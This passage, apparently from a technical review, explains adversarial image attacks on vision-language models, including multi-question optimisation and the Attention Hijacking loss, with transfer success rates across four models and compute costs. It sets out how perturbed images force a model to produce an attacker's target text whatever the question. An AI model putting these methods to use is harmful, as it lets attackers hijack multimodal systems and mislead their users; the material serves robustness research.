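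Meeting the condition didn't guarantee success, even for the question about the main object. Zhang and colleagues rounded the pixel values to whole levels afterwards, and the test question contained an extra instruction to answer with only the object's name. Either change can push a target that barely ranks first out of first place. Requiring the target to lead by a margin, as the Carlini-Wagner loss does, would give some protection.

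The obvious remedy is to optimise the image for many questions at once:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{q \in Q} -\log P(S \mid x+\delta,\, q)$$

Each term has an exact gradient, so the attacker has to do more computation but doesn't need to approximate anything. Bailey and colleagues did this with 52,000 instructions and tested the resulting images on 1,000 other instructions, again requiring an exact match. Zhang and colleagues give the success rate as 94% at a limit of 4/255. Optimising an image took up to 12 hours on an A100, a processor built for training neural networks.

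### Keeping attention on the image

Attention Hijacking needs far fewer questions. Wang, Liu and colleagues first examined what InternVL-2.5's response tokens attended to during an ordinary attack. As the attack progressed, some heads in the middle layers shifted attention from the question to the image. This pattern persisted when the perturbed image still worked with a new question, but broke down when the image failed.

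They therefore added a loss that rewards the pattern directly. For each response token $t$ and each selected attention head $h$, let $\bar{A}^{h}_{\text{img}}(t)$ be the average attention to an image token and $\bar{A}^{h}_{\text{txt}}(t)$ the average attention to a question token. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h} \sum_{t} \max\left(0,\; r - \frac{\bar{A}^{h}_{\text{img}}(t)}{\bar{A}^{h}_{\text{txt}}(t) + \tau}\right)^{2}$$

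where $\tau$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Like the margin loss, it stops pushing once the ratio reaches $r$, which they set to 1.5. This is stricter than it sounds, because images usually have many more tokens than questions. With 256 image tokens and 16 question tokens, a ratio of 1.5 means that the image receives 24 times as much attention in total.

The full attack applies this loss to 40% of the heads in every layer and uses three wordings of the question. The table shows how often the perturbed VLGuard images still produced the exact target when the question changed.

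| Model | Reworded question: PGD | Reworded question: VMA | Reworded question: Attention Hijacking | Unrelated question: PGD | Unrelated question: VMA | Unrelated question: Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0% | 51.2% | 86.0% | 23.8% | 8.6% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 34.1% | 3.5% | 97.1% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.2% | 15.0% | 79.0% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 66.2% |
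| DeepSeek-VL | 83.1% | 19.2% | 89.0% | 29.6% | 0.1% | 64.5% |

VMA almost never worked with an unrelated question and did worse than projected gradient descent on all four models, although it had been the better attack on the same images with the original question. Adam evidently found perturbations that fitted one question very closely.

The comparison somewhat favours Attention Hijacking, since the other attacks used only one wording. But in a test with one target on InternVL-2.5, extra wordings raised projected gradient descent's success rate on unrelated questions only from 1.2% to 12.2%. Attention Hijacking reached 96.0% without extra wordings and 99.6% with them. Its success rate was 14.0% when the attention loss was removed. Smaller perturbations worked less well, but even at 4/255 the full attack succeeded on 73.6% of unrelated questions.

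The reason the attention loss works is less clear. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that if a response token pays little attention to the question, changing the question can't much alter the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. Their derivation omits the contribution of other tokens, such as earlier words of the response, which can also carry information about the question. They also tested a loss that pushed all the attention onto the image and spread it evenly over the image tokens. It succeeded with only 20.0% of unrelated questions, so directing attention to the image is not enough by itself. An even spread may prevent the model from using the patches that encode the target.

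None of this carries over well to other models. Images optimised on InternVL-2.5 rarely worked on the other three, whichever attack had produced them.

### What the full gradient costs

An attack through a whole vision-language model requires far more computing resources than an attack on a classifier, mostly because the language model is so large. The attacker doesn't update its weights, but has to keep them in memory, along with the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Zini and colleagues list 3.7 billion parameters for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, including 670 million in the encoder. The version with 72 billion parameters uses the same encoder, which then makes up only 0.9% of the model.

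An attack on the encoder alone should take about as much compute as an attack on a classifier of the same size. Zini and colleagues found that the full attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B took more than twelve times as long as the encoder-only attack. That gap is larger than the ratio of parameters would suggest, but they report only this one timing comparison.

The length of the target adds little computation to each step. LLaVA-1.5 converts an image into 576 tokens, so a target of 11 tokens lengthens the input by about 2%. Attention Hijacking also adds little time if it uses a single question, because it reuses attention weights that the forward pass has already computed. Each step takes 1.12 times as long as a step of projected gradient descent with one question, and 3.53 times as long with three wordings of the question.

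The number of steps can matter even more. Malik and colleagues used 10 steps when they tested encoders as classifiers and 10,000 when they forced LLaVA to produce a target caption. The thousandfold difference partly reflects the harder goal, since the classifier attacks only had to make the label wrong. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps in their main experiments because their resources did not allow more, and they expected longer runs to succeed more often.
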